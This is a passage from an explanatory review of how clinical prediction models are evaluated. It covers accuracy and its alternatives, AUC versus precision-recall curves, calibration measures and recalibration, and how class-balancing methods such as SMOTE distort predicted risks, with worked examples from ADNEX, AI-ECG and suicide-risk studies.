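The same thing happened with real patients. ADNEX's probabilities were too low for the 894 women awaiting surgery, so Van Calster and colleagues used the women's outcomes to correct them. This put more women above the 10% threshold, and the model found 13 more cancers and produced 105 more false positives. That is about eight false positives for each extra cancer, and the threshold allows up to nine. Yet accuracy fell from 79.4% to 69.1%, balanced accuracy from 0.80 to 0.70, kappa from 0.59 to 0.39, the Matthews correlation from 0.63 to 0.48 and F1 from 0.82 to 0.76. Net benefit, which unlike these measures weights the errors by the threshold, rose very slightly.

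Accuracy is proper only at a threshold of 50%, where false positives and false negatives count equally. Balanced accuracy is proper only when the threshold equals the prevalence. Few clinical thresholds match either value.

Van Calster and colleagues also argue that the literature on class imbalance confuses prevalence with the harm caused by an error. Prevalence describes the patients who come to a clinic, while the harm depends on what the doctor will do next, such as operate or start a drug, so the rarity of a disease does not determine how harmful it is to miss. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) quotes earlier advice consistent with this view, which is to fit the model to the training data without balancing the classes and to account for the harms of errors when turning its probabilities into decisions.

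Where doctors have agreed on a threshold, this argument is decisive. A 10% threshold means that they will accept a low positive predictive value, so it makes little sense to choose a model by a measure that is high only when that value is high. The case for the Matthews correlation is stronger when software returns only labels and nobody has specified how to weigh false positives against false negatives. Even then, Chicco and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot summarize the whole table, which takes three to describe: prevalence, sensitivity and specificity. They also warn against comparing Matthews correlations between studies. In their example, a classifier with 70% sensitivity and specificity scores 0.4 on balanced data, while a better one, with 80% for both, scores 0.3 where 5% of patients are ill.

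### Artificially balanced test sets

Evaluators sometimes avoid the accuracy paradox by testing a model on equal numbers of ill and healthy people, as in the autism study described earlier. But often nobody chooses the prevalence. Chicco and colleagues describe medical data sets in which doctors combine records of patients they treat for a disease with those of healthy controls, so the prevalence depends on how many controls they happened to include.

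Suppose the evaluator tests the clinic's model on 500 ill and 500 healthy people. If its sensitivity and specificity are the same as in the clinic, it flags 400 of the ill and 50 of the healthy, so 89% of the people it flags are ill. In the clinic, 40 of the 135 people it flags are ill, or 30%.

| Measure | Clinic, 5% ill | Best no-skill value | Balanced test set, 50% ill | Best no-skill value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
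| Accuracy | 89.5% | 95% | 85% | 50% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.39 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.45 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| F1 | 0.43 | 0.095 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 5% | 89% | 50% |

Anyone who knows the clinic's prevalence can correct the positive predictive value. The balanced set has eight true positives for each false positive. The clinic has 19 healthy patients for every ill one, so its ratio of true to false positives is 8 to 19, and the positive predictive value is 8/27, or 30%. A paper that reports only the 89%, without the sensitivity and specificity or the full table, makes this correction harder and may lead doctors to trust alarms that are usually false.

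The correction assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. They may change, because a dataset built from known patients and healthy volunteers tends to leave out the people who are hardest to classify.

### A screening model for weak hearts

Carter, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm*, tested software that looks for a low ejection fraction in an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. A low ejection fraction means that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out 40% or less of its blood with each beat. The researchers used records from patients at four US sites who had also had a heart ultrasound within 30 days. Of the 13,960 patients in the main analysis, 1,096 (7.9%) had a low ejection fraction. The software had a sensitivity of 84.5% and a specificity of 83.6%.

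From these figures, the accuracy is about 83.7%, while calling every heart normal would have been right 92.1% of the time. The positive predictive value was 30.5%, so more than two thirds of the alarms were false. But the software cleared 78% of the patients, and only 1.6% of them had a low ejection fraction. Carter and colleagues therefore suggest using it to decide who can put off an ultrasound scan when there are no other signs of heart trouble. A reader would not have inferred that use from the accuracy or the other summary measures (balanced accuracy 0.84, kappa 0.38, Matthews correlation 0.44, F1 0.45).

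The result applies only to recordings the software could read. The software rejected 2,040 of the original 16,000, mostly because of incompatible settings on the ECG machine. Counting all of these as errors lowers sensitivity to 76.5% and specificity to 72.7%. The software's maker, Anumana, paid for the study, although Mayo Clinic, which developed the original algorithm, analysed the data.

The choice of patients can also change sensitivity and specificity. In Carter and colleagues' data, the software flagged 92.3% of patients whose ejection fraction was 30% or lower and 13.7% of those with a normal value of 50% or higher. A test set of only these two groups would have given a sensitivity of 92.3% and a specificity of 86.3%, both higher than in the full sample, because it would have excluded everyone near the 40% cut-off.

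*Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases* pools five external studies of such software, including this one, and finds a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 79%. Prevalence in the test sets ranged from 6.0% to 15.6%. If the pooled rates held across that range, accuracy would rise only from 79.4% to 80.1%, while the positive predictive value would double from 21% to 43%. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* reports an even wider range of positive predictive values: 32.0% to 83.3% in groups where a low ejection fraction was relatively common, but only 4.9% to 6.9% among outpatients. At those outpatient rates, a hospital would have to scan between 14 and 20 flagged patients to find one with a low ejection fraction.

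## Measuring ranking with the area under the ROC curve

Accuracy and its four replacements all need a threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which comes from signal detection theory, shows a model's sensitivity and specificity at every threshold. The AUC is the area under this curve.

### Drawing the curve and counting pairs

An example with seven patients shows how to draw a ROC curve. Three patients have the disease (the cases), and a model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The other four do not (the controls), and their probabilities are 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The analyst starts with a threshold so high that every patient counts as low risk, then lowers it past one patient's probability at a time. At each threshold, the analyst plots the sensitivity on the vertical axis and the false positive rate, which is 1 minus the specificity, on the horizontal axis.

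| Threshold | Patient added to the high-risk group | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | case | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.7 | control | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.6 | case | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.4 | control | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| 0.3 | case | 1 | 2/4 |
| 0.2 | control | 1 | 3/4 |
| 0.1 | control | 1 | 1 |

The curve is a staircase that goes up by 1/3 for each case and right by 1/4 for each control. If the model had ranked all three cases first, the curve would have gone straight up and then straight across, and the area under it would have been 1.

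Each step to the right represents one control and adds a column to the area under the curve. The column is 1/4 wide, and its height is the share of cases with a higher probability than that control. The control at 0.7 has one of the three cases above it, so its column has an area of 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12. The control at 0.4 has two cases above it and adds 2/12. The last two controls have all three cases above them and add 3/12 each. The total is 9/12, or 0.75.

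There are also 3 × 4 = 12 ways to pair a case with a control, and each twelfth of the area under the curve corresponds to one pair in which the case has the higher predicted probability. The AUC is therefore the share of pairs that the model orders correctly. If a case and a control have the same predicted probability, the threshold passes both at once, the curve rises diagonally, and the pair counts as half a correctly ordered pair.

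In the ADNEX surgical data, the 434 women with cancer and the 460 without make 199,640 pairs. Van Calster and colleagues report an AUC of 0.911 for ADNEX, so the model put about 182,000 of them in the right order. The 10% threshold is one point on the model's ROC curve, with a sensitivity of 95.4% and a false positive rate of 35.7%.

### What the AUC leaves out

If the model divided all seven predictions by ten, the patients would stay in the same order and the AUC would still be 0.75. The original probabilities add up to 3.2 expected cases, close to the actual three, but the new ones add up to only 0.32. The AUC doesn't measure calibration, which is whether the probabilities are right. Van Calster and colleagues make the same point with ADNEX. Dividing its probabilities by 100 would leave every woman below the 10% threshold, but the AUC would still be 0.911. The AUC was also 0.911 before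 and after they corrected the model's probabilities, which had been too low.

A model that ranks patients at random puts the case first in half of all pairs on average, so its expected AUC is 0.5. A model that gives every patient the same probability also has an AUC of 0.5, because every pair is a tie. Both results hold at any prevalence.

An AUC below 0.5 means that the model ranks more pairs in the wrong order than in the right one. In a small sample, this may be due to chance. Three cases and four controls can be ranked in 35 different orders, and 15 of them give an AUC below 0.5. In a large sample, the first thing to check is whether the outcome was coded backwards, since swapping the labels turns an AUC of 0.2 into 0.8. A predictor may also work in the opposite direction in new patients, and leave-one-out cross-validation can give a model without skill an AUC below 0.5.

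ADNEX's AUC of 0.911 describes how well it ranks pairs of women, one with cancer and one without. It doesn't mean that ADNEX diagnoses 91.1% of women correctly; at the 10% threshold, its accuracy was 79.4%. Doctors don't have to decide which of two such women is ill. In *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, White, Parsons and colleagues (2023) found abstracts that mistook the AUC for a sensitivity, a specificity or a regression coefficient, and one that reported a "highest" AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance.

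No particular AUC shows that a model is useful, because the AUC does not account for the harm each kind of error does. A modest AUC may also be the best that any model could achieve. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) simulated patients whose true risks had an AUC of 0.80. No model could do better on average, because chance decided which patients at a given risk fell ill.

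### Labels and the values researchers publish

Many papers nevertheless label AUC values with words. An AUC of 0.75 is "acceptable" on one scale that White and colleagues quote and "fair" on two others, while *Risk prediction models for dysphagia after radiotherapy* classes it as "excellent". An AUC of 0.65 is "poor" on one scale and "acceptable" on another. The boundaries have no scientific basis and usually fall at round numbers. A label can also hide which data produced the AUC. *Early warning of postoperative recurrence in trigeminal neuralgia*, a review, describes a pooled AUC of 0.86 as "good", although it comes from the same patients used to fit the models and the review found strong signs of publication bias.

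White and colleagues suspected that researchers were treating the labels as targets. In July 2022 they downloaded PubMed, a large database of medical research, and searched more than 19 million abstracts with a text-extraction program, which found 306,888 AUC values in 96,986 abstracts. They set aside the 92,529 values that were confidence limits, sorted the rest into bins 0.01 wide, and compared the counts with a smooth curve. They left out values with a single decimal place, such as 0.8, because rounding alone would have produced spikes.

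The counts jumped just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and were lower than expected just below, and the excess amounted to thousands of values. If researchers had simply reported what they found, the counts should have risen and fallen smoothly. The same jumps appeared when White and colleagues kept only the highest value in each abstract.

They attribute the pattern to "hacking", in which researchers re-analyse their data until the AUC passes a boundary. A team can try hundreds of combinations of predictors, drop patients who are hard to fit, or split the data at random many times and keep the split with the highest AUC. Journals may also prefer to publish higher values. But the pattern was similar in *PLOS ONE*, which does not select papers for novelty or impact, and this suggests that authors are at least partly responsible. The study cannot identify which individual values are inflated, and some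 papers may have reported weaker results outside the abstract.

### Prevalence and case mix

Changing only the prevalence does not change the AUC. Suppose the four controls become 40, with ten people at each of the four probabilities. The prevalence falls from 43% to 7%, but the model orders 90 of 120 pairs correctly, so the AUC is still 0.75. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues, 2024) simulated data sets with one, nine or 99 controls per case and found the same median AUC for all three.

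This holds only if the added controls resemble the original ones. The mix of patients, or case mix, can change the AUC a lot. In the clinic, predicting a 10% risk for patients over 60 and 1.7% for younger ones gives an AUC of 0.71. In a clinic that admits only people over 60, everyone would get the same 10% prediction, which would be as accurate for them as before, but the AUC would be 0.5.

Choosing controls who are all young and healthy has the opposite effect. When the scores of cases and controls both follow bell curves, *Surrogate-guided sampling designs for classification of rare outcomes from electronic medical records* (2019) gives the formula

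AUC = Φ[(μ₁ − μ₀)/√(σ₁² + σ₀²)],

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean scores of cases and controls, σ₁ and σ₀ are their standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Suppose the score is simply the patient's age. If the cases average 70 years and the other patients 60, both with a standard deviation of 10, the AUC is Φ(0.71), or 0.76. If a researcher replaces those other patients with volunteers who average 30 years, with a standard deviation of 5, the AUC is Φ(3.58), which is above 0.999. A nearly perfect score would then show only that the volunteers were young.

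Something similar happened with programs that search genomes for the genes of microRNAs, small molecules that regulate other genes. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, tested five of them on two data sets. MiRFinder had an AUC of 0.992 when the controls were real microRNA sequences with their letters shuffled, and 0.772 when they were realistic candidates from a worm's genome. The AUC fell by even more for three of the other programs but rose slightly for the fourth, RNAmicro. The real genes also differed between the two data sets, so the controls may not explain the whole drop.

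A change in prevalence often comes with a change in case mix. In the simulation with an AUC of 0.80, the event rate was 10%. When the researchers lowered or raised every patient's risk to give event rates of 3% or 30%, the AUC of the true risks was between 0.77 and 0.83, because the kinds of patients who fell ill had changed. For reasons like these, Van Calster and colleagues advise against comparing two models by AUCs from different populations; both models should be scored on the same patients.

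### The dispute over rare events

Suppose 1,000 people have a disease and 1,000 do not, and a model finds half the cases with a false positive rate of 16%. It produces 500 true positives and 160 false positives, so its positive predictive value is 76%. With 10,000 healthy people instead, the same point on the ROC curve gives 1,600 false positives and a positive predictive value of 24%. Saito and Rehmsmeier use this example to argue that ROC curves can mislead readers when the event is rare.

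They recommend the precision-recall curve, which plots the positive predictive value (precision) against the sensitivity (recall) at every threshold. The usual estimate of the area under this curve is average precision, the mean of the positive predictive values obtained by setting the threshold at each case's probability in turn. For the seven patients the values are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/5, which average 0.76. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) reports average precision beside the AUC and notes that joining the points with straight lines would overestimate the area.

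A model that flags patients at random has a positive predictive value equal to the prevalence, so the prevalence is the chance level for the area under the precision-recall curve. For the seven patients, this is 0.43. With 40 controls instead of four, the chance level falls to 0.07 and average precision falls from 0.76 to 0.43, while the AUC stays at 0.75. For ADNEX in the surgical data, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.895 and the chance level was 0.485.

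Saito and Rehmsmeier also simulated two classifiers that both had an AUC of 0.8. One placed many more cases at the very top of its ranking, and its precision-recall area was higher. This difference matters to anyone who can follow up only the highest-ranked candidates. Sofaer, Hoeting and Jarnevich (2019), in *The area under the precision‐recall curve as a performance metric*, recommend the precision-recall area for models that guide field surveys for species. In medicine, Adhikari, Normand and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting performance metrics for prediction with rare outcomes*, also warn that the AUC can mislead.

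Van Calster and colleagues reply that the AUC measures only ranking, and does so accurately. They advise against the precision-recall area for medical decisions because it ignores true negatives, has no clear interpretation and mixes ranking with usefulness. They do not settle whether this advice applies to tasks such as finding lesions in a scan, where true negatives cannot be counted. Richardson and colleagues add that precision-recall areas from data sets with different prevalences are not comparable, even after subtracting the chance level or dividing by it. To compare classifiers at the top of the ranking, they suggest using the area under only the first part of the ROC curve, up to a false positive rate of 10%. Van Calster and colleagues also reject partial areas, because the cut-off is not based on the harms of false positives and false negatives.

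McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, worked out exactly how the two areas differ. Let t take the value of each case's probability in turn, and let FPR(t) be the false positive rate and F(t) the share of all patients flagged at that threshold. Then

AUC = 1 − average of FPR(t),

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − π) × average of FPR(t)/F(t).

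Near the top of the ranking, the model has flagged few patients, so F(t) is small and each false positive lowers average precision more. Among the seven patients, the model misranks two neighbouring pairs: it places the control at 0.7 above the case at 0.6, and the control at 0.4 above the case at 0.3. Correcting either pair raises the AUC from 0.75 to 0.83. Correcting the higher pair raises average precision from 0.76 to 0.87, but correcting the lower pair raises it only to 0.81.

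In cancer screening, the ranking mistake at the lower score may well be the more serious, because a doctor is more likely to miss a patient scored 0.3 than one scored 0.6. McDermott and colleagues therefore prefer the AUC when missed cases do serious harm, although it weights the two mistakes equally. They accept the area under the precision-recall curve when false positives are expensive and fairness between groups is not at stake, as in choosing molecules for costly laboratory tests.

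Their concern about fairness is that selecting models by precision-recall area may improve the ranking mainly within a high-prevalence group, because patients from that group tend to fill the top ranks. In simulations with two groups, with prevalences of 5% and 1%, selecting models this way widened the gap between the groups' AUCs. On four real data sets, the results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences, and the effect was clearer where the prevalences differed more.

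McDermott and colleagues also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claimed the area under the precision-recall curve was better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim.

### Trying both areas on rare events

Two invented models for the clinic both have an AUC of 0.70 but differ widely in average precision. A "rule-in" model ranks 20 of the 50 ill patients above everyone else and scatters the other 30 at random among the healthy patients. A "rule-out" model ranks 380 of the 950 healthy patients below everyone else and leaves the remaining 620 people, including all 50 ill patients, in random order. Average precision is about 0.46 for the rule-in model and 0.08 for the rule-out model, which is not far above the chance level of 0.05.

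If the clinic has only 20 treatment places, the rule-in model is far better, and the AUC does not show this. The rule-out model can be better if the doctors are instead deciding who should have a cheap scan. Scanning the 620 people it does not rule out, rather than the rule-in model's top 20, finds 30 more ill patients and adds 570 false positives, or 19 for each extra ill patient found. Any threshold below 5% allows more than 19 false positives per ill patient found, so the rule-out model is better at those thresholds despite its low average precision.

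The two areas can also rank real classifiers in opposite orders. The worm data contained 111 microRNA genes and 13,444 controls, a prevalence of 0.8%. RNAmicro had a higher AUC than MiRFinder (0.886 against 0.772) but a smaller precision-recall area (0.054 against 0.106). A laboratory that could test only a few candidates would probably prefer MiRFinder, but RNAmicro might be better for finding most of the genes.

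In *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events*, Minus, Coley and colleagues (2025) predicted suicide attempts after mental health visits, using samples of a million visits drawn from about 3 million to have different event rates. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.867 when 0.46% of visits preceded an attempt and 0.868 when 1.84% did. But among the 5% of visits with the highest predicted risk, the positive predictive value was 4.7% in the first sample and 18.1% in the second. A health system that followed up those 50,000 visits would be following up about 2,400 that preceded an attempt in the first sample and about 9,100 in the second.

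The AUC correctly shows that the model ranks patients equally well in both samples, but it does not help staff plan the follow-up. They need the positive predictive value and sensitivity at the threshold they intend to use. The area under the precision-recall curve does not provide these figures either, because it averages over thresholds they will not use.

Rare events make the AUC less reliable when the data contain few of them. Minus and colleagues found that the number of events mattered, rather than the event rate. With about 1,000 events in the training data, cross-validated estimates of the AUC were almost unbiased at every event rate they tried. With far fewer, the estimates could be biased and their confidence intervals too narrow. A logistic regression with 149 predictors also ranked patients badly when trained on few events. Its true AUC was 0.53 when it trained on 5,000 visits,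 of which about 25 preceded an attempt, compared with 0.86 when it trained on a million visits.

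## Checking whether the probabilities match observed frequencies

The AUC does not measure calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, so evaluators check it separately. Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four increasingly strict levels of calibration: mean, weak, moderate and strong.

### Mean calibration

Mean calibration requires only that the average predicted probability equal the prevalence. The observed-to-expected ratio checks this by dividing the observed number of events by the expected number, which is the sum of the predicted probabilities. For the 894 women awaiting surgery, ADNEX's probabilities add up to about 353 expected cancers, but 434 women had cancer. The ratio is 1.23 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.29), so the probabilities were too low on average.

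The calibration intercept measures the same error on the scale that logistic regression uses. The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of its odds, L = ln[p/(1 − p)], which is 0 at 50%, −2.20 at 10% and 2.20 at 90%. The evaluator fits this logistic regression to the patients' outcomes:

logit(probability of the event) = a + L.

The coefficient of L is fixed at 1, so the regression estimates only a. If a is positive, the predictions are too low on average, and if it is negative, they are too high. For ADNEX, a is 0.81 (0.62 to 1.01). Adding 0.81 to a logit multiplies the odds by e^0.81, or 2.25. For example, a predicted risk of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, which the correction raises to 1 to 4, a risk of 20%.

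### Weak calibration

Predictions can be right on average and still be too extreme. Suppose a model gives half of its patients a risk of 10% and the other half 90%, but the event occurs in 25% of the first half and 75% of the second. The average prediction and the prevalence are both 50%, so the observed-to-expected ratio is exactly 1. To detect the problem, the evaluator lets the regression estimate the coefficient of L as well:

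logit(probability of the event) = a′ + bL.

The coefficient b is the calibration slope. In this example it is 0.5, because the logits of 25% and 75% are half those of 10% and 90%. A slope below 1 means that the predictions lie too close to 0 and 1, which is typical of an overfitted model. A slope above 1 means that they lie too close to the prevalence. (A table in the supplement to Van Calster and colleagues' preprint reverses these two meanings, but the main text has them right.)

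Weak calibration requires both a correct average prediction and a slope of 1. ADNEX's slope was 0.93 (0.83 to 1.05), so the spread of its probabilities was about right. The main problem was that the probabilities were too low.

### Moderate calibration and the calibration plot

The intercept and slope describe a straight line on the logit scale, so they can miss predictions that are too high in the middle of the range and too low at both ends. Moderate calibration rules this out by requiring that, among patients given any predicted probability x, a proportion x have the event.

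Evaluators compare predicted probabilities with observed frequencies using a calibration plot, also called a reliability diagram. In the simpler version, they sort patients by predicted probability, divide them into five or ten groups of equal size, and plot the share of events in each group against the group's average prediction. A perfectly calibrated model gives points on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. Points above the diagonal mean that the predictions are too low.

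How a grouped plot looks depends on how the evaluator forms the groups, and one group may contain patients with very different predictions. A smoothed plot avoids groups by using a method such as loess to estimate the event frequency at each probability from patients with similar predictions. ADNEX's smoothed curve lies almost entirely above the diagonal, so its probabilities were too low across nearly the whole range. Van Calster and colleagues consider the plot with confidence intervals to be the most informative check of calibration, because it shows where the predictions are wrong and in which direction.

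### Summarising the plot in one number

The expected calibration error (ECE) summarises a grouped plot. If group g contains N_g of the N patients, has an average prediction p̄_g and an observed share of events ȳ_g, then

ECE = Σ (N_g/N) × |p̄_g − ȳ_g|.

The integrated calibration index (ICI) does the same for a smoothed plot by averaging, over all patients, the absolute difference between each patient's prediction and the height of the smoothed curve at that prediction. The reliability term of the Brier score is similar to the ECE but squares the gaps.

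ADNEX had an ECE of 0.091 and an ICI of 0.094, so its predictions differed from the observed frequencies by about nine percentage points on average. Its average prediction was 39.5%, nine points below the prevalence of 48.5%, so nearly all of its calibration error came from predictions that were too low.

The ECE depends on the choice of groups, or bins. Suppose a model gives 400 patients one of four probabilities:

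| Predicted probability | Patients | Patients with the event | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 15% | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 25% | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| 35% | 100 | 30 | 30% |

The ECE of the same predictions changes with the choice of bins. With four bins, one for each prediction, every gap is five percentage points and the ECE is 0.05. If the evaluator merges the two middle bins, the merged bin's average prediction and observed frequency are both 20%, so it has no gap and the ECE falls to 0.025. With two bins, one for predictions below 20% and one for those above, the errors cancel within each bin and the ECE is 0.

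Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because a bin with few patients will show a gap by chance even if the predictions are correct. In Van Calster and colleagues' simulated data sets of 1,000 patients, the true probabilities had an average ECE of 0.033 and an average ICI of 0.021. An ECE of 0.03 in a data set of that size may therefore be only noise. Comparing ECEs from studies with different bins or numbers of patients can also mislead.

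Older studies often use the Hosmer-Lemeshow test instead. It groups patients by predicted risk, squares the difference between observed and expected events in each group, divides by the variance expected by chance, and adds up the results. A large total gives a small p-value, which is evidence against good calibration.

Sample size strongly affects the test result. Suppose a model predicts 10% for a group of 20 patients and four have the event, twice as many as expected. The group contributes (4 − 2)²/1.8 = 2.2 to the test statistic, below the 3.84 that a single group would need for significance at the 5% level. In a group of 100,000 patients with the same prediction, an observed frequency of 10.2% contributes 200²/9,000 = 4.4, which is significant even though a difference of 0.2 percentage points would rarely affect treatment. Researchers with small samples may therefore claim good calibration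 because the test found nothing, and those with very large samples may reject a model over a trivial error. The p-value also doesn't show the size or direction of the error.

### Strong calibration and subgroups

Predicting 5% for everyone in the clinic gives 50 expected events, and 50 patients are ill, so the observed-to-expected ratio is 1. All the patients fall into one group, whose observed frequency matches its prediction, so the ECE is 0 and the model even meets the definition of moderate calibration. Yet it is useless for telling patients apart, with an AUC of 0.5. (It has no calibration slope, since the predictions do not vary.)

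The single prediction of 5% is half the observed frequency for patients over 60 (10%) and three times the observed frequency for younger patients (1.7%).

Strong calibration requires the predictions to match the observed frequency for every combination of predictor values, such as age, blood result and scan feature. Van Calster and colleagues consider this unachievable in practice. Evaluators can still test it partially by drawing separate calibration plots for subgroups, as Van Calster and colleagues did for ADNEX in women before and after menopause. The subgroup variable need not be a predictor in the model, so the same method can check whether a model gives accurate risks for patients from a minority group.

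### Repairing the probabilities

If an evaluator has patients with known outcomes, logistic recalibration can correct both the level and the spread of the predictions. It reuses the regression for the calibration slope:

1. Convert each patient's predicted probability to its logit, L.
2. Fit a logistic regression of the outcomes on L to obtain a′ and b.
3. For each new patient, calculate a′ + bL and convert it back to a probability, 1/(1 + e^−(a′ + bL)).

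For example, if a′ is 0.5 and b is 0.8, a prediction of 10% becomes 22%, 50% becomes 62%, and 90% becomes 91%. Machine-learning researchers use a very similar method called Platt scaling. When the only problem is that predictions are too high or too low overall, the evaluator can fix b at 1 and estimate just the intercept.

Recalibration keeps patients in the same order as long as b is positive, so it cannot improve the AUC. A recalibrated model also needs to be tested on patients who were not used to recalibrate it. Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX on the 894 women and scored it on the same women, which reduced the ECE to 0.017. They also obtained a ratio of 1.00 and a slope of 1.00, but the fitting guarantees both values for those women, so neither is evidence that the recalibrated model would be calibrated for other women.

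Isotonic regression and temperature scaling are alternatives to logistic recalibration. Isotonic regression replaces the smooth formula with a rising step function, which can follow a more irregular curve. Temperature scaling, popular for neural networks, divides the logits by a single number. For a binary outcome, this changes only the spread of the predictions. It leaves a prediction of 50% unchanged and moves predictions above and below 50% in opposite directions, so temperature scaling could not have corrected ADNEX.

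### Correcting for a different prevalence

Sometimes a hospital knows how common a disease is among its patients but has no outcomes with which to recalibrate a model. If the prevalence was π₀ in the training data and is π₁ in the hospital, the correction is

new odds = old odds × [π₁/(1 − π₁)] / [π₀/(1 − π₀)].

The formula follows from Bayes' theorem. A patient's odds of disease equal the odds before any test multiplied by the strength of the evidence from the patient's results. The odds before testing depend on the prevalence, and the correction replaces only those odds.

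Suppose developers train a model on equal numbers of ill and healthy people, and the clinic, where prevalence is 5%, starts using it. The training odds are 1 and the clinic's odds are 0.05/0.95, or 1/19. A prediction of 0.9 has odds of 9. Multiplying by 1/19 gives corrected odds of 0.47, or a probability of 0.32. The uncorrected model would have to predict 0.95 for a patient's true risk to reach 0.5.

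The correction does not fix a difference in case mix. If the developers chose young volunteers as healthy controls, for example, the strength of the evidence is also wrong.

### Why balancing the training data distorts probabilities

When an event is rare, developers often balance the training data. Random oversampling duplicates patients with the event until the two classes are the same size, and random undersampling discards patients without it. SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique) creates artificial patients with the event, each at a point between a real patient with the event and one of that patient's nearest neighbours. Class weighting leaves the data unchanged but makes errors on the rarer class count more during training, which has much the same effect as duplicating patients with the event.

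The model's predicted probabilities are then too high. After full balancing, the odds of the event in the training data are 1, so the formula for a changed prevalence gives an expected calibration intercept of about ln[π/(1 − π)]. This is −2.2 when 10% of patients have the event and −4.6 when 1% do.

Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, found almost exactly these values when they simulated logistic regression in 24 scenarios. After balancing by any of the three resampling methods, the median intercepts were −2.1 or lower at an event rate of 10% and −4.5 or lower at 1%. Without balancing, they were between −0.05 and 0.03. Balancing did not raise the AUC, and undersampling often lowered it because it discarded so much data. In the most extreme scenario, undersampling left an average of 25 patients with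 the event and 25 without to fit a model with 24 predictors.

They also analysed data from 3,369 premenopausal women with ovarian tumours, 20% of them malignant. At a threshold of 50%, a model trained on the original data found only 31% of the cancers in the test set, with a specificity of 96%. Low sensitivity like this leads developers to balance their data. Balancing raised sensitivity to around 70% and lowered specificity to around 75%. Lowering the original model's threshold to 19%, the prevalence in the training data, had about the same effect. The balanced models also overestimated risk, with calibration intercepts between −1.32 and −1.50. At thresholds of 30% or more, they would have led to so much unnecessary treatment that using them was worse than treating no one.

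Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2025) later extended the result beyond logistic regression in *The Harms of Class Imbalance Corrections for Machine Learning Based Prediction Models*. They simulated machine-learning models and again found that balancing the classes led to overestimated risks, which recalibration could not always correct.

*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) tested the three resampling methods on ten clinical data sets with 605,842 patients. The AUC typically fell by 0.002 to 0.01, while the Brier score typically worsened by 0.029 to 0.080. One of the models predicts coronary artery disease, which 11.1% of the patients had. Oversampling left its AUC at 0.76 but moved its calibration intercept from 0.05 to −2.08, which is the logit of 11.1%. Its Brier score rose from 0.089 to 0.201, about twice the 0.099 that predicting the prevalence for everyone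 would score.

The direction of the error depends on which class is rarer. In a data set of patients with sepsis, the event was survival, which occurred in 92.6% of cases, so balancing the classes made the predicted probabilities too low, with a calibration intercept of about 2.5.

In one data set, undersampling raised the AUC of a random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care from 0.88 to 0.91, but its Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118. Andersen and colleagues recommend training on the original data and adjusting the threshold. They always balanced the classes fully, so milder resampling might do less harm.

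Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, is less critical of SMOTE. Across five public data sets and two types of model built from decision trees, the average results were:

| Training method | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.052 | 0.850 |
| Class weighting | 0.058 | 0.861 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.867 |
| Random oversampling | 0.064 | 0.863 |
| Random undersampling | 0.186 | 0.839 |
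| SMOTE, then Platt scaling | 0.021 | 0.848 |

SMOTE did little harm here, but four of the five data sets had a class ratio of at most about 3 to 1, so balancing changed the prevalence much less than it would for a rare disease. Platt scaling brought the ECE below the original model's, but the gain in AUC disappeared. Liu did not apply Platt scaling to the models trained on the original data, so the table does not show whether SMOTE contributed anything to the final result.

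In the fifth data set, only 1.4% of cases had the event, and undersampling raised the ECE from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes the increase to the small size of the training set, about 50 cases, because a model trained on another balanced sample of that size did equally badly. But both samples also had a false prevalence of 50%, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of sample size from that of the false prevalence.

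Liu also reports that the prevalence correction restores calibration after undersampling but not after SMOTE. Undersampling keeps real patients and changes only the proportions of the two classes, whereas SMOTE adds artificial patients and so also changes what patients with the event look like.

Many studies of SMOTE could not have detected this harm. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, a review from November 2026, examined 71 empirical studies and found that none reported a measure of calibration. The review also describes a test of 1,566 clinical models on four health databases, in which random oversampling and undersampling generally did not raise the AUC and led to overestimated risks.

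### How well current medical models are calibrated

Andersen and colleagues' results also show how well clinical models are calibrated without resampling. Of the 15 models they trained on original data, 13 had an intercept within 0.5 of zero, and 13 had a slope between 0.8 and 1.2. The random forest for low blood sugar had the worst slope, 0.11, despite its AUC of 0.88. A model for cardiovascular death had an intercept of −3.30, close to what full balancing would produce at its event rate of about 3%, even though its training data had not been resampled. The researchers do not explain this result. Most of these tests used patients from the same source as the training data, where good calibration is easier to achieve than in a new hospital.

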